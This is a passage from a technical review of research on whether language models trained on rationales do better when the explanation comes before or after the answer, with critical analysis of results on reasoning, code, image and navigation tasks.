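As evidence, the researchers plot GPT-2 Large's training loss on StrategyQA separately for questions that the student gets right and questions that it gets wrong. The two curves stay close together in explanation-first training but move apart as answer-first training continues. The researchers attribute the widening gap to rationales that defend wrong answers.

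The gap has a simpler source. In the answer-first order, part of the loss comes from predicting the answer from the question alone, and this part is bound to be larger for questions the student gets wrong. On a yes-or-no question, a student that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 on it, while one that gives it 0.2 has a loss of 1.61. In explanation-first training, the teacher's rationale usually reveals the answer before the student has to predict it, so the loss on the answer is small whether or not the student would get the question right on its own. A student trained on bare answers should show the same widening gap, even though it has no rationales to amplify anything.

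How much of the plotted gap this explains depends on whether the loss is summed over the whole target or averaged per token, because a single answer token counts for little in an average over a long text. The paper does not report separate losses for the answer and the rationale. If a gap remained on the rationale alone, at least two things could cause it. A student that hasn't learned a relevant fact is likely to get the question wrong and also to assign the fact a low probability when the rationale states it. Alternatively, the student may start to favor the wrong answer while processing the question, and this preference may still affect its predictions after the correct answer appears. The second explanation is close to what the researchers have in mind. To support it, they would need to show that, among questions whose relevant facts the student has learned equally well, the rationale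 loss rises with the student's preference for the wrong answer.

One could also build the mechanism into training by having the student answer first and placing its answer, right or wrong, before the teacher's rationale. But when the answer is wrong, the rationale would contradict it, so the student would learn to write explanations that contradict its own answers.

The paper documents how students behave after training, when they have to continue from their own answers. One test question was whether Nicole Kidman would be an ideal choice to play the comic-book character Psylocke. The answer-first student wrongly answered no, on the grounds that Psylocke is a male-dominated character, although she is female. This is rationalization in the sense used here if the false belief played no part in producing the "no", but we can't tell from the output alone whether it did.

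### Choosing an order for each question

Chen and colleagues also trained students that can use either order. They first train two students, one in each order, holding out each fifth of the data in turn so that overfitting doesn't distort the next stage. For every training question, they measure each student's loss on its own version of the target. The question becomes an explanation-first example if the explanation-first student has the lower loss, and an answer-first example otherwise. They then train a new student on the mixture, together with a small extra module. The module takes the question and its length in words and produces 50 vectors, known as a soft prompt, which steer the student towards one order or the other.

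This method scored best or tied for best on every data set with both student models. It averaged 17.95 per cent for GPT-2 and 12.85 per cent for T5 over the six arithmetic sets, about 1.3 points above answer-first training in each case. On MultiArith, T5 improved from 12.22 to 16.11 per cent.

A perfect model would have the same total loss in both orders, so this sorting rule's choices reflect what the particular student finds hard. If the student can only reach an answer by writing out the steps, the rule should be more likely to put the explanation first, as the researchers intend. But a rationale has many more tokens than an answer, so the choice may depend largely on how predictable the rationale is in each order. The rule also does not measure which order leads the student to the right answer.

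The sorted questions suggest that it partly works. The trained student explained first when asked whether a hundred thousand lolcats would fit on a first-generation iPhone, and answered first when asked whether Christmas falls in winter. But it also explained first for "Does ontology require a scalpel?" and answered first when asked whether food can be cooked in the cosmic microwave background. The researchers attribute such cases to the student's own strengths and weaknesses, which may not match what a person finds difficult.

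Simply mixing the two orders did not help. A basic version without the module put the answer first for questions the answer-first student had got right, and the explanation first for the rest. GPT-2 then scored 62.88 per cent on StrategyQA and 20.55 on MultiArith, below training on answers alone. Adding only the module or only the better sorting rule gained about a point at most, while adding both raised the scores to 65.06 and 25.55. The paper includes no student that has the module and always answers first, and none trained on a random mixture, so some of the improvement could come from the module's extra parameters.

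### Separate-task training as a control

Separate-task training, introduced by Hsieh and colleagues, is a useful way to test whether a rationale in answer-first data helps because it follows the answer in the same text. If so, separating the two should remove the benefit.

Chen and colleagues ran this method on four of their data sets: MultiArith, Tracking Shuffled Objects, Last Letter Concatenation and StrategyQA. The table gives average accuracy over the four.

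| Training format | GPT-2 Large | T5-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 31.4% | 36.8% |
| Explanation-first | 31.5% | 31.6% |
| Answer-first | 33.6% | 35.9% |
| Separate-task | 32.8% | 35.7% |

Separate-task training scores within a point of answer-first training for both students. Both formats score higher than training on answers alone for GPT-2 and slightly lower for T5. When the answer and rationale are in different sequences, the rationale's loss sends no gradient through the position where the network predicts the answer, so it can affect the answer only by changing weights that the two tasks share. The similar scores suggest that most of any effect the rationales have comes through these shared weights, although differences of this size over four data sets could hide a small effect of position.

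Comparing this method across papers is risky. Li and colleagues quote 65.5 per cent accuracy on SVAMP for a T5-Large student trained by Hsieh and colleagues' method. Their own explanation-first student achieved about half that, and the explanation-first T5 in the 12-data-set comparison achieved about a fifteenth. The training format alone cannot explain a range from 4 to 65 per cent for one student model on one data set. Choices about the data, the teacher and the form of the answer must matter a great deal, and only comparisons within a single set-up can isolate the effect of the order.

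### Larger students

The largest student in either 2024 comparison has about two billion parameters. Explanation-first training is harder for a student than answer-first training because the student must write a sound rationale before answering, and small models often fail to do this. A larger student might benefit more from explaining first.

Li and colleagues trained T5-Large and two models with seven billion parameters on either answers alone or explanations followed by answers. On GSM8K, explaining first raised accuracy from 7.4 to 10.5 per cent for T5-Large, from 10.6 to 40.1 for LLaMA2-7B, and from 9.4 to 34.2 for CodeLlama-7B. The gain was about 3 points for T5-Large and about 25 or more for the larger models, which differ from T5 in design and earlier training as well as size. In the 12-data-set comparison, no student gained more than a point on any arithmetic set by explaining first.

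The same pattern is less convincing on StrategyQA. Explaining first raised T5-Large from 50.2 to 54.3 per cent and LLaMA2-7B from 51.2 to 67.7. But guessing on yes-or-no questions would score about 50 per cent, so the students trained on answers alone had learned almost nothing. Chen and colleagues' T5-Large reached 63.46 per cent on the same data set with answers alone. LLaMA2-7B's lead over that figure would be about 4 points instead of 16.5.

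Li and colleagues did not train any students to answer first and explain afterwards, so their results do not show whether a larger model would also gain more from that order. But the results make it doubtful that the ranking found with small students holds in general. On arithmetic, a seven-billion-parameter student trained to answer first would have to score nearly 30 points higher than one trained on answers alone to match LLaMA2-7B's explanation-first score. The largest gain from answer-first training in the two 2024 comparisons was 16 points, on science questions.

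## Mathematics, code, images and video

The distillation comparisons that favoured answer-first training used questions with short answers. By contrast, a contest mathematics problem may take dozens of steps to reach an answer, a program may be hundreds of tokens long, and an agent following directions through a building has to give a new answer at every move.

### Contest problems and school problems

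Answering first should reduce accuracy most in mathematics, where one wrong intermediate value usually makes the final answer wrong. An and colleagues' multiplication experiment is consistent with this, as are the large gains on GSM8K when seven-billion-parameter student models wrote their steps first.

Sin and colleagues measured how much a justification can improve an answer that comes before it. They tested ten open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, on the American AMC contests (AMC 8, 10 and 12, for progressively older pupils) and on the harder Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). They compared a prompt that asked for the answer directly with one that told the model to state the answer immediately and then justify it. The table shows their results averaged over the ten models.

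| Problems | Direct answer | Answer, then justification | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 8 | 15.4% | 19.9% | 4.5 |
| AMC 10 | 14.3% | 17.6% | 3.3 |
| AMC 12 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 2.0 |
| HMMT, November | 5.2% | 6.3% | 1.1 |
| HMMT, February | 4.3% | 5.2% | 0.9 |
| GSM8K | 27.2% | 27.3% | 0.1 |

Sin and colleagues express the gains as percentages of the direct score and conclude that the method works particularly well on problems with many steps. Measured in percentage points, the gain shrinks as the contests get harder. Llama-3.1 8B more than doubled its AMC 12 score, from 4.43 to 10.70 per cent, but those figures are consistent with 29 correct answers instead of 12 on a set of 271 problems. In the February HMMT, the average gain is about four problems in 416.

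The GSM8K results don't fit either reading. Its problems are far easier than the HMMT's, yet the average gain was almost zero and four of the ten models did slightly worse. Sin and colleagues suggest that there is less room for improvement where direct answers are already good, but these models got only 27 per cent right on average.

Both prompts used the same weights, so this test does not show the effect of training, but it suggests that an instruction alone might produce part of any gain that researchers credit to answer-first training. Sin and colleagues did not compare their prompt with reasoning before the answer, and they accept that problems requiring a deep search may still need written steps. On GSM8K, asking for a justification after the answer added only 0.1 points, while other models gained 25 to 30 points from writing the steps first.

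### Programs before their explanations

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought in Code Generation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a data set that keeps the reasoning separate from the program, so that they could compare the two training orders directly. Models that learned to write the program first and explain it afterwards did better by a relative 9.86 per cent. An improvement of that size would take a reasoning-first model that solved 50 problems in 100 to about 55.

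Liu and colleagues also report that putting the reasoning first, the usual order, did not significantly improve the code. As in Chen and colleagues' distillation experiments, answering first may therefore look better partly because the students gained little from explaining first. The result may also vary between models. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, describe the study as showing that the benefits of reasoning depend on a model's architecture and scale.

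A program differs from a one-letter answer because it can contain its own intermediate steps. A program for the carpet problem might read:

```
floor = 11 * 15
needed = floor - 16
print(needed)
```

The model that writes this program never has to work out 165 or 149, because the computer that runs the code does the arithmetic. The model only has to choose the right operations, one line at a time, with the earlier lines in its context. The limit on what a network can compute in one pass therefore matters much less here than for a student model that must write "149" straight after the question.

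*Code to Think, Think to Code* (2025), a survey of reasoning and code, covers two methods for solving mathematical problems, Program of Thoughts and Program-aided language models, which put the whole reasoning process into a program that a computer can run. The survey also describes an analysis in which the benefit varied with the type of problem and the complexity of the code.

If the program is already a derivation, putting an explanation before it means working through the same steps twice, first in English and then in Python. The English version adds little, and a mistake in it can carry over into the code. This would explain Liu and colleagues' result without assuming latent derivation.

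Putting the explanation first would not help all programs equally. To find the shortest route through a maze, for example, a programmer has to choose a search method before writing much code, and a poor choice may ruin the rest of the program. A plan could improve that choice, while an explanation after the code would come too late to change it. A model could also think partway through writing the program. *Think Anywhere in Code Generation* (2026) criticises most existing training methods for code for putting all the thinking at the start.

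### Who writes the plan

Prompting experiments show that putting a good plan before the code can help. Jin and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 480 billion parameters on six sets of Python problems. Supplying plans that either divided the task into parts or followed a fixed template raised the share of programs that passed every test on the first attempt by 5 to 12 per cent on average. Just telling a model to think step by step often lowered that share.

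In the successful versions, however, GPT-5-Mini wrote the plan and another model wrote the code. GPT-5-Mini's plans led to scores 7.5 per cent higher than those achieved with a seven-billion-parameter model's plans, written to the same template. With a poor plan, the coding model could do worse than with no plan. An explanation-first student has to write its own plan, so it is more like the coding model with a weak planner than the one with GPT-5-Mini. Jin and colleagues' gains are therefore compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that writing the code first works better.

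Jin and colleagues describe a plan's value as the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the code. With *X* for the problem, *Y* for the code, *C* for the plan and *H* for uncertainty, this is

*I*(*Y*; *C* | *X*) = *H*(*Y* | *X*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*, *C*)

Strictly, this quantity is zero if the planner was given only the problem, because an ideal reader could then infer from the problem everything the plan reveals about the code. GPT-5-Mini's plans must have helped by supplying reasoning that the coding models could not easily produce themselves.

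The student's earlier training may also matter. In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Abdelhalim and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting improved the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B by 13.4 per cent but made the instruction-tuned version 15.2 per cent worse. The results of comparing explanation-first with answer-first training could therefore depend on which version researchers start from.

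### Questions about pictures

Liang and colleagues compared the two orders on three picture tasks. A-OKVQA has multiple-choice questions that require outside knowledge, for example to infer from the number 30 on a cake that someone is turning thirty. In e-SNLI-VE, the model decides whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Winoground tests whether a model can match two captions to two pictures when the captions use the same words in different arrangements.

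They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B on explanation-first and answer-first data together, then ran each model in each order. The table gives the results after fine-tuning. The e-SNLI-VE figures are F1 scores averaged over the three labels. F1 combines how many of a label's cases the model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label. The other figures are accuracy in per cent, and the Winoground figures are averages over four equal subtasks.

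| Task | Qwen, explanation first | Qwen, answer first | LLaVA, explanation first | LLaVA, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA, 1,075 easier questions | 86.5 | 88.0 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| A-OKVQA, 70 harder questions | 77.1 | 75.7 | 73.9 | 76.3 |
| e-SNLI-VE | 80.6 | 83.0 | 77.2 | 80.8 |
| Winoground | 68.0 | 70.8 | 53.8 | 53.9 |

The clearest difference is on e-SNLI-VE, which has more than 14,000 test examples. Answering first was better for both models and on all three labels. In 2020, Do and colleagues found a similar loss of about three points from explaining first, with much weaker networks. Written reasoning might help most on the harder A-OKVQA questions, but there are only 70 of them, and Qwen got only one more right when it explained first.

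Each model learned both orders, so these differences arise when the model is used and don't show what training on one order alone would teach. Answers given first may have benefited from the explanation-first examples, since both orders used the same weights. No model was trained on answers alone, so the results can't show whether the rationales helped.

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the effect of order on Qwen's contradiction scores. Before fine-tuning, Qwen scored 79.2 when it explained first and 52.1 when it answered first. Afterwards, the scores were 87.4 and 88.4. The model had learned to make the judgement without writing anything first. It may have learned to reason silently, but it could just as easily have learned more about how the data set uses its labels.

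On Winoground, the large differences in accuracy between the two orders mostly reflect a change in which picture Qwen tended to choose. Before fine-tuning, it matched the first caption correctly 71.5 per cent of the time when it explained first and 42.5 per cent when it answered first. For the second caption, the figures were 55.5 and 82.5 per cent. The correct picture was always the first one for the first caption and the second one for the second. If every wrong reply named the other picture, Qwen chose the second picture about 42 per cent of the time when it explained first and 70 per cent when it answered first. Its average accuracy across the two captions was almost the same in both orders, at 63.5 and 62.5 per cent.

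Student models trained to explain before answering can fail to reach an answer even when their rationales have not been scrambled or masked. In *Balanced Thinking*, Perek, Wiesel and colleagues (2026) trained three models of three to seven billion parameters to reason before answering questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Between 2.3 and 4.8 per cent of replies contained no marked answer. The researchers point out that the reasoning in one such training corpus is on average 150 times as long as the answer, so the answer makes up very little of the loss.

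Fewer replies went unfinished when Perek and colleagues averaged the loss separately over the reasoning and the answer and gradually reduced the weight on the reasoning. For LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, the share of unfinished replies fell from 4.76 to 2.78 per cent, and accuracy rose from 80.17 to 82.6 per cent. The additional finished replies could account for most of that rise.

### Film clips and a preference for the last option

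In a study of questions about film clips, explaining before answering again coincided with a preference for one answer position. Singh, Challagundla and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Distillation*, fine-tuned InternVL2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, on 900 multiple-choice questions from the CinePile data set. They chose questions for which the student's two most probable answers were closest in probability before fine-tuning. A four-billion-parameter teacher was given each question with its correct answer and generated a rationale of no more than 20 tokens.

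When the rationale came before the answer, the student tended to choose the last option, which Singh and colleagues call an "Option E bias". They report no accuracy for this version, so the size of the loss is unknown. They suggest that reasoning before the answer overburdens a small model and that training works better when the answer comes early in the target. The student may also have often written rationales that didn't indicate any option, and then chosen the last one by default. With 900 examples, it had little opportunity to learn how to choose an option based on a rationale.

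The original model got 30.34 per cent right. Training on the 900 answers alone raised this to 36.34 per cent, and adding the rationales after the answers raised it to 38.34 per cent. The teacher scored 39.89 per cent. When Singh and colleagues replaced the rationales with random text of similar length, accuracy fell to 28 per cent.

Wadhwa and colleagues' scrambled rationales still contained the relevant words and preserved most of the gain, whereas the student trained with unrelated text here scored more than eight points lower than one trained on answers alone. The two results support the view that a rationale placed after the answer helps through its relevant content. They also suggest that irrelevant text in that position can make the student's answers worse, even though the student gives the answer first.

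However, the published scores follow patterns that separate test runs would almost never produce. Singh and colleagues also chose training questions at random and by difficulty, and tested the student on five categories of question. With questions chosen by difficulty, adding rationales raised the average and all five category scores by exactly 1.50 points. With random questions, it raised the average and four of the five category scores by exactly 1.50 points. The scores for the difficulty-based version without rationales are also the midpoint, to within rounding, of the scores for the other two selection methods, both on average and in every category. It would be unwise to rely on these numbers without an explanation or an independent replication.

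### Finding the way through a building

*Aux-Think* (2025) compares ways of training an agent to follow written directions through simulated buildings. The agent reached its destination on 11.4 per cent of routes when it reasoned before each action and on 29.0 per cent when it acted first and explained afterwards. An agent trained without reasoning did significantly better than either.

These gaps are much larger than those on picture questions, and one likely reason is the number of moves. An agent that chooses correctly 99 per cent of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, will complete a 70-move route about half the time. At 97 per cent, it will complete the route about 12 per cent of the time. A small effect of training on each choice can therefore become a large effect on the whole route. In the experiment, both kinds of reasoning agent almost always failed on routes of more than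 70 steps.

*Aux-Think* attributes the answer-first agent's losses to poor-quality reasoning in its training. The agent took almost as long as the explanation-first one, averaging 28.97 seconds against 30.62, so it evidently wrote its explanations during use instead of stopping after each action. If those explanations stayed in its context, a faulty one could have led the agent to a wrong next move. This can't happen with a single question, because the explanation comes after the only answer.

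The paper's own method succeeded on 41.3 per cent of routes and took 1.25 seconds. The agent had time to write little or no reasoning before acting, so the method probably resembles separate-task training.

Sin and colleagues cite the navigation result alongside work on visual tasks by a different Li and colleagues (2025), who also found that answer-first fine-tuning did worse than fine-tuning without reasoning. Adding a rationale after the answer can evidently hurt performance as well as improve it.

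### Where each order wins

The table lists the direct comparisons of the two orders, including the earlier ones on short answers and arithmetic. A dash means a detail is not available.

| Task | Study | Model size (parameters) | Rationale length | Is the answer one token? | Which order won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense and science questions | Wadhwa and colleagues | Up to about 2 billion | About 36 tokens | Yes, a letter | Answer-first |
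| Arithmetic | Chen and colleagues | Under 800 million | – | Not always | Answer-first on most sets, explanation-first on GSM8K |
| Four-digit multiplication | An and colleagues | 2 and 7 billion | Full working | No, up to eight digits | Explanation-first |
| Programs | Liu and colleagues | – | – | No | Answer-first |
| Whether a picture supports a sentence | Liang and colleagues | 7 billion | Short | A single label | Answer-first, by 2 to 4 points |
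| Knowledge questions about pictures | Liang and colleagues | 7 billion | Short | Yes, a letter | Little difference |
| Matching captions and pictures | Liang and colleagues | 7 billion | Short | A choice of two | Answer-first for Qwen, no difference for LLaVA |
| Film clips | Singh and colleagues | 2 billion | Up to 20 tokens | Yes, a letter | Answer-first, without a score for explanation-first |
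| Navigation | *Aux-Think* | – | – | No, a series of actions | Answer-first, but no reasoning was better |

Whether the answer has room for the student's intermediate steps matters more than its length, which does not predict the better order. Programs, the longest answers in the table, have that room and worked better before the explanation, while products of eight digits or fewer lack it and worked better after. Most questions about pictures need few written steps, so putting a rationale before the answer mainly gives the student a chance to make a mistake.

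The student model must also be able to write the steps correctly, and Chen and colleagues' small students often could not do this in arithmetic. Model size alone does not reliably predict which order works better, since seven-billion-parameter models still did better answering first on e-SNLI-VE, where the judgement requires little step-by-step reasoning.

This pattern does not explain why putting rationales after the answer helped on multiple-choice questions but hurt in navigation. None of these studies trained student models of seven billion parameters or more in both orders on multi-step word problems, so the evidence for the pattern is weakest in the case that matters most.

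## Training only on the justification

Ordinary answer-first training puts a loss on both the answer and the rationale after it, so when answers improve, it is hard to tell which loss was responsible. Masking the loss on the answer tokens can separate the two. The model then trains only on the justification, so any gain in accuracy must come indirectly, from learning to write justifications.

### What the masked loss can change

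Sin and colleagues used this kind of training. With *x* for the question, *y* for the correct answer and *c*₁ to *c*ₜ for the tokens of the justification, their loss is

*L* = −Σ*ᵢ* log *P*(*cᵢ* | *x*, *y*, *c*₁, …, *cᵢ*₋₁)

In the carpet problem, the training text still has "149" before the steps. The model receives that number as input, but assigning it a low probability adds nothing to the loss.

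The loss on the steps can still reach the computation at "Answer:" through attention, as it does in ordinary answer-first training. For the reverse case, in which only the answer contributes to the loss, *EKLAV* (2026) likewise notes that masking removes a token's own loss but not its influence on later tokens. Without the answer's loss, however, nothing at "Answer:" would train the network to turn an early 165 into 149. The model would need to have that skill already, or learn it from training at other positions, which use the same weights.

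A model trained only on the justification may not learn to justify the answer it was given. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) describes training a model this way to write reasoning for a given question and answer. The model tended to ignore the answer, and some of its reasoning led to a wrong one. The paper suggests this happened because the reasoning is much longer than the answer. The remedy was to add a second loss, which is positive unless the model's average probability for reasoning that ends correctly exceeds its average probability for reasoning that ends incorrectly by a fixed margin. Another model had written the training reasoning without seeing the answer, so much of it may have been predictable from the question alone. Justifications written for a known answer may depend more on that answer.

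### Ten models and 3,500 problems

Sin and colleagues collected about 3,500 mathematics problems with whole-number answers and removed any that overlapped with their tests. About a third came from a collection of algebra word problems and 13 per cent from olympiads. Each model received the problems with their answers and wrote a formal, proof-like justification for each. The researchers discarded and regenerated justifications that had fewer than 20 words or revealed the answer too early. They then fine-tuned each model on its own justifications using LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training took three passes through the data in batches of 32, or only about 330 updates.

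The ten models are the same ones tested earlier with prompts alone. The table compares the direct prompt, the prompt that also asks for a justification, and tuning. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard has a mix of reasoning tasks.

| Test | Direct prompt | Prompt asking for a justification | Tuned on justifications |
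|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 10 | 14.3% | 17.6% | 18.5% |
| AMC 12 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 13.3% |
| HMMT, November | 5.2% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| HMMT, February | 4.3% | 5.2% | 5.9% |
| GSM8K | 27.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| GPQA | 39.1% | 43.3% | 44.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 49.1% | 50.6% | 50.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 58.0% | 59.0% | 59.2% |

AMC 8 is omitted because its published results appear to contain an error. The AMC 8 scores for Qwen3.5 27B fit a test of 445 problems, the size of AMC 10, whereas the other nine models' scores fit a test of 268. The model's 136 per cent gain from prompting on AMC 8 is also one of the largest headline gains.

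The paper's headline figures for tuning are relative gains over direct prompting of 48.9 per cent on the AMC contests, 42.0 on HMMT, 12.7 on GPQA and 2.8 on GSM8K. In absolute terms, tuned models gained about 4 points on AMC 10, 1.6 on each HMMT set, 5 on GPQA and half a point on GSM8K. Most of the larger gains came from the prompt without any training, including 4.2 of the 5.2 points on GPQA. Across the eight tests in the table, tuning added an average of 0.6 points over the prompt alone.

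Tuning also produced lower scores than the prompt alone in 22 of the 90 combinations of model and test, including six of the ten on MMLU-Pro. Seven combinations scored below the direct prompt. Gemma-3 27B dropped from 15.1 to 12.6 per cent on AMC 12, and Llama-3.1 8B dropped from 45.7 to 43.7 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard.

As with prompting, a large percentage change can come from a few problems. On the February HMMT, Qwen3.5 4B rose from 14 correct answers out of 416 to 22, a gain of 57 per cent, while Ministral-3 8B fell from 19 to 14, a loss of 26 per cent. The paper also gives the sampling temperature as 0.7 in one place and zero in another, so it is unclear how much randomness in the models' replies contributed to these changes.

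### The same training, three times over

An appendix has better evidence. For three of the models, Sin and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, both with the answer masked and with it included in the loss, and kept everything else the same. The table compares their averages with the earlier scores for the prompt alone.

| Model and test | Prompt alone | Tuned, answer in the loss | Tuned, answer masked |
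|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, AMC 10 | 10.79% | 9.75% | 10.86% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, GPQA | 42.92% | 40.90% | 42.87% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, MMLU-Pro | 45.57% | 44.90% | 45.70% |
| Ministral-3 14B, AMC 10 | 15.51% | 14.51% | 16.01% |
| Ministral-3 14B, GPQA | 39.78% | 35.51% | 39.68% |
| Ministral-3 14B, MMLU-Pro | 54.57% | 51.43% | 54.91% |
| Llama-3.3 70B, AMC 10 | 33.03% | 32.01% | 33.15% |
| Llama-3.3 70B, GPQA | 49.21% | 48.09% | 49.36% |
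| Llama-3.3 70B, MMLU-Pro | 53.37% | 51.67% | 53.31% |

Masking the answer from the loss gave better results than including it in all nine rows, by an average of 1.9 points. Sin and colleagues conclude that the gains did not require direct training on the answer. But masked tuning was on average only 0.1 points better than the prompt without tuning, and tuning with the answer in the loss was worse than the prompt in every row. Masking therefore seems to help mainly by preventing tuning from lowering scores. Tuning may still have helped on AMC 12 and HMMT, which are not in this comparison.

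Including the answer in the loss can do damage because a model can easily predict its own justifications but can barely predict the answer to a contest problem before working through it. The answer may therefore supply a large part of the gradient despite being short, and the easiest thing for the model to learn from it is which whole numbers are common.

The published results don't include a tuned model tested with the plain direct prompt. Sin and colleagues say training can internalize post-reasoning. If so, tuned models should keep most of the benefit of asking for a justification even when the prompt doesn't ask for one.

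### A model's own words and an expert's

Sin and colleagues compared training Mistral-Small (24 billion parameters) on its own justifications with training it on those of a stronger model. On GPQA, it scored 45.2 per cent after training on its own justifications, 36.4 after training on the stronger model's, and 38.4 after training on its own rewording of the stronger model's. The differences were under 1.1 points on MATH, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard.

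The untuned model scored 37.8 on GPQA with the direct prompt and 40.2 with the justification prompt, so training on expert text produced lower scores than no training. This fits poorly with the enriched-signal account, since an expert's justifications should contain more that the student doesn't know. Sin and colleagues suggest that the model's own style suits its internal representations better. The size of the advantage is doubtful, though, because Mistral-Small's 5-point GPQA gain from tuning was the largest among the ten models, and the average gain was about 1 point.

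There is also a mathematical reason to expect self-written text to teach little. A model's average gradient over texts that it samples from its own distribution is zero:

Σ*c* *P*(*c*) ∇log *P*(*c*) = Σ*c* ∇*P*(*c*) = ∇1 = 0

The sum runs over all possible justifications *c*, and the last step holds because their probabilities add up to one. If Sin and colleagues had sampled each justification under exactly the conditions used in training, and kept them all, the first update would on average have changed nothing. This did not hold in practice because they used a special prompt, filtered the justifications, and repeated a finite sample three times. At the start of training, the model therefore consistently learned only what the prompt and filter favoured, such as a proof-like style, so the justifications are unlikely to have taught it new silent calculations.

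### Silent reasoning or a change of manner

Sin and colleagues think that having to justify an answer encourages a model to form a coherent line of reasoning internally before answering. In training, this would be a case of the pre-caching hypothesis. In prompting, it cannot be the full explanation, because the words "and justify your answer" come before the answer in the context and can influence it directly.

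For the untuned models, the appendices largely rule out the possibility that the longer prompt led to some reasoning before the answer. The median number of tokens up to and including the answer was 10.5 with the direct prompt and 10.9 with the longer one. Unreadable answers cannot explain a gain of four points either, because at least 99.6 per cent of replies in each of the 90 combinations gave a readable answer before the justification. There are no separate figures for tuned models.

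When the researchers switched on the models' built-in thinking, the same wording had a very different effect. Qwen3 8B scored 23.5 per cent on AMC 8 when told only to state its answer immediately, an instruction that led it to skip its thinking on 78 per cent of the problems. It scored 91.8 per cent when also asked to justify its answer. Asking for a justification can therefore greatly change how a model replies without making it any better at silent calculation.

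Asking for something other than a justification also produced part of the benefit. Sin and colleagues asked three models for a summary or a statement of confidence after the answer. Average accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 41.6 per cent with the direct prompt, 43.5 with a summary, 44.4 with a confidence statement and 45.3 with a justification. On GPQA, accuracy was slightly lower with the summary than with the direct prompt. Justification gave the highest accuracy on all three tests, so the content of the request does seem to matter, though the difference between one request and the next best is only one or two points.

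A few models account for much of the prompt's average gain. The three Qwen models contributed about 80 per cent of the gain on GPQA, and Llama-3.1 8B contributed two thirds of the gain on MMLU-Pro, where its score rose from 27.5 to 37.2 per cent. A rise that large on a test that relies heavily on knowledge looks more like the loss of a bias, such as a preference for certain answer letters, than the start of silent reasoning.

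The GSM8K result is the strongest evidence against latent derivation. The calculations are short, and the models can clearly apply the methods, since Qwen3.5 4B gets 95.8 per cent right when it writes out its reasoning. But without written steps it scored 19.3 per cent with the direct prompt, 19.5 per cent with the justification prompt and 20.2 per cent after tuning.

The transfer from mathematics to science could mean that training strengthened reasoning in general. Sin and colleagues tested this by training on MMLU, a set of mostly factual questions, instead of mathematics. The mathematics-trained models did better on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard in all ten cases and on GPQA in six. But the average differences were only 0.5 to 0.8 points, and on GPQA the MMLU-trained models also scored slightly above the prompt alone. Since those models weren't trained on mathematics, their gain could reflect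 a general change in how models respond.

### Random words after a rating

If any text after the answer can help, the reason may lie in how training works rather than in what the text means. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) tested this on a different sort of problem in *Regularization Through Reasoning*. They trained Mistral-7B to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and relevance. Three models, each using four prompts, had produced 12 ratings with explanations for every conversation. The researchers averaged the ratings and had a model merge the explanations into one.

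They don't explicitly say whether the rating came before the explanation, but several details suggest it did. They call the targets "label-explanation pairs", calculate the test loss on ratings alone, and recommend the method even where nobody needs explanations when the model is used. Unlike Sin and colleagues, they kept the rating in the loss.

Adding explanations lowered the test loss on all three qualities in all six data sets. For naturalness, training a model on a mixture of the six gave an average squared error of 0.0179 with ratings alone and 0.0124 with explanations. Explanations of 25 to 50 words worked about as well as full-length ones. The explanations tended to open with an overall verdict, so a short extract still contained the main judgement.

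The researchers then replaced the explanations with random words of several kinds:

- Words from an ordinary dictionary gave little or no benefit, and on some data sets the model did slightly worse than with ratings alone.
- Words drawn from the whole collection of explanations consistently beat ratings alone.
- Words drawn only from explanations of the same rating did somewhat better again.

Real explanations did better than all of them. In the versions that drew words according to their frequency, the average error was about 0.016, roughly a third of the way from the error with ratings alone to the error with real explanations.

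These random words are a stricter test than the shuffled rationales of Wadhwa and colleagues, which still contained the words relevant to each question. Here, once the model has read the rating, the words contain no further information about the conversation, so they cannot supply a missing fact or a step towards the rating. Shah and colleagues suggest that they act as noise that reduces overfitting. The model trained on ratings alone often began to overfit after one pass through the data, while the loss of the explanation-trained model stayed level.

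A simpler possible explanation is that the extra words dilute the rating's share of the loss. If the loss is an average over all tokens, a rating followed by fifty words has about a fiftieth of the weight it would have alone, so the model fits it more slowly. Training on ratings alone at a lower learning rate would show how much this matters. Dilution can't be the full explanation, because dictionary words also dilute the rating, though their unpredictability may do separate harm. It also can't explain a gain when the answer is masked from the loss, because the answer then has no weight to dilute.

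Shah and colleagues also examined the networks' layers. With explanations in the training data, the probabilities read from layers 26 to 31 were more spread out, while those from the last layer, the 32nd, were usually slightly more concentrated. They interpret this as fuller deliberation before a decision. Wadhwa and colleagues had found nearly the opposite pattern, with answer-first students assigning high probability to the correct label at an earlier layer. Spread-out probabilities are also weak evidence of deliberation. A model trained only on ratings writes nothing else, so its later layers can concentrate probability on five numbers, whereas those of a model that will go on to write an explanation may already give some probability to words in the explanation.

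### A deciding experiment

Sin and colleagues did not train a model on answers alone or on justifications from the wrong problems. An answer-only control would show whether 3,500 extra mathematics problems are enough to produce the gain, but it would need careful scoring. For example, *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on short answers to questions about medical images. Its exact-match accuracy on its training questions fell from 56.6 to 2.3 per cent, even though its loss on the correct answers improved greatly. The model had started to write comma-separated lists and hardly ever stopped, but the first item was exactly right 72 per cent of the time.

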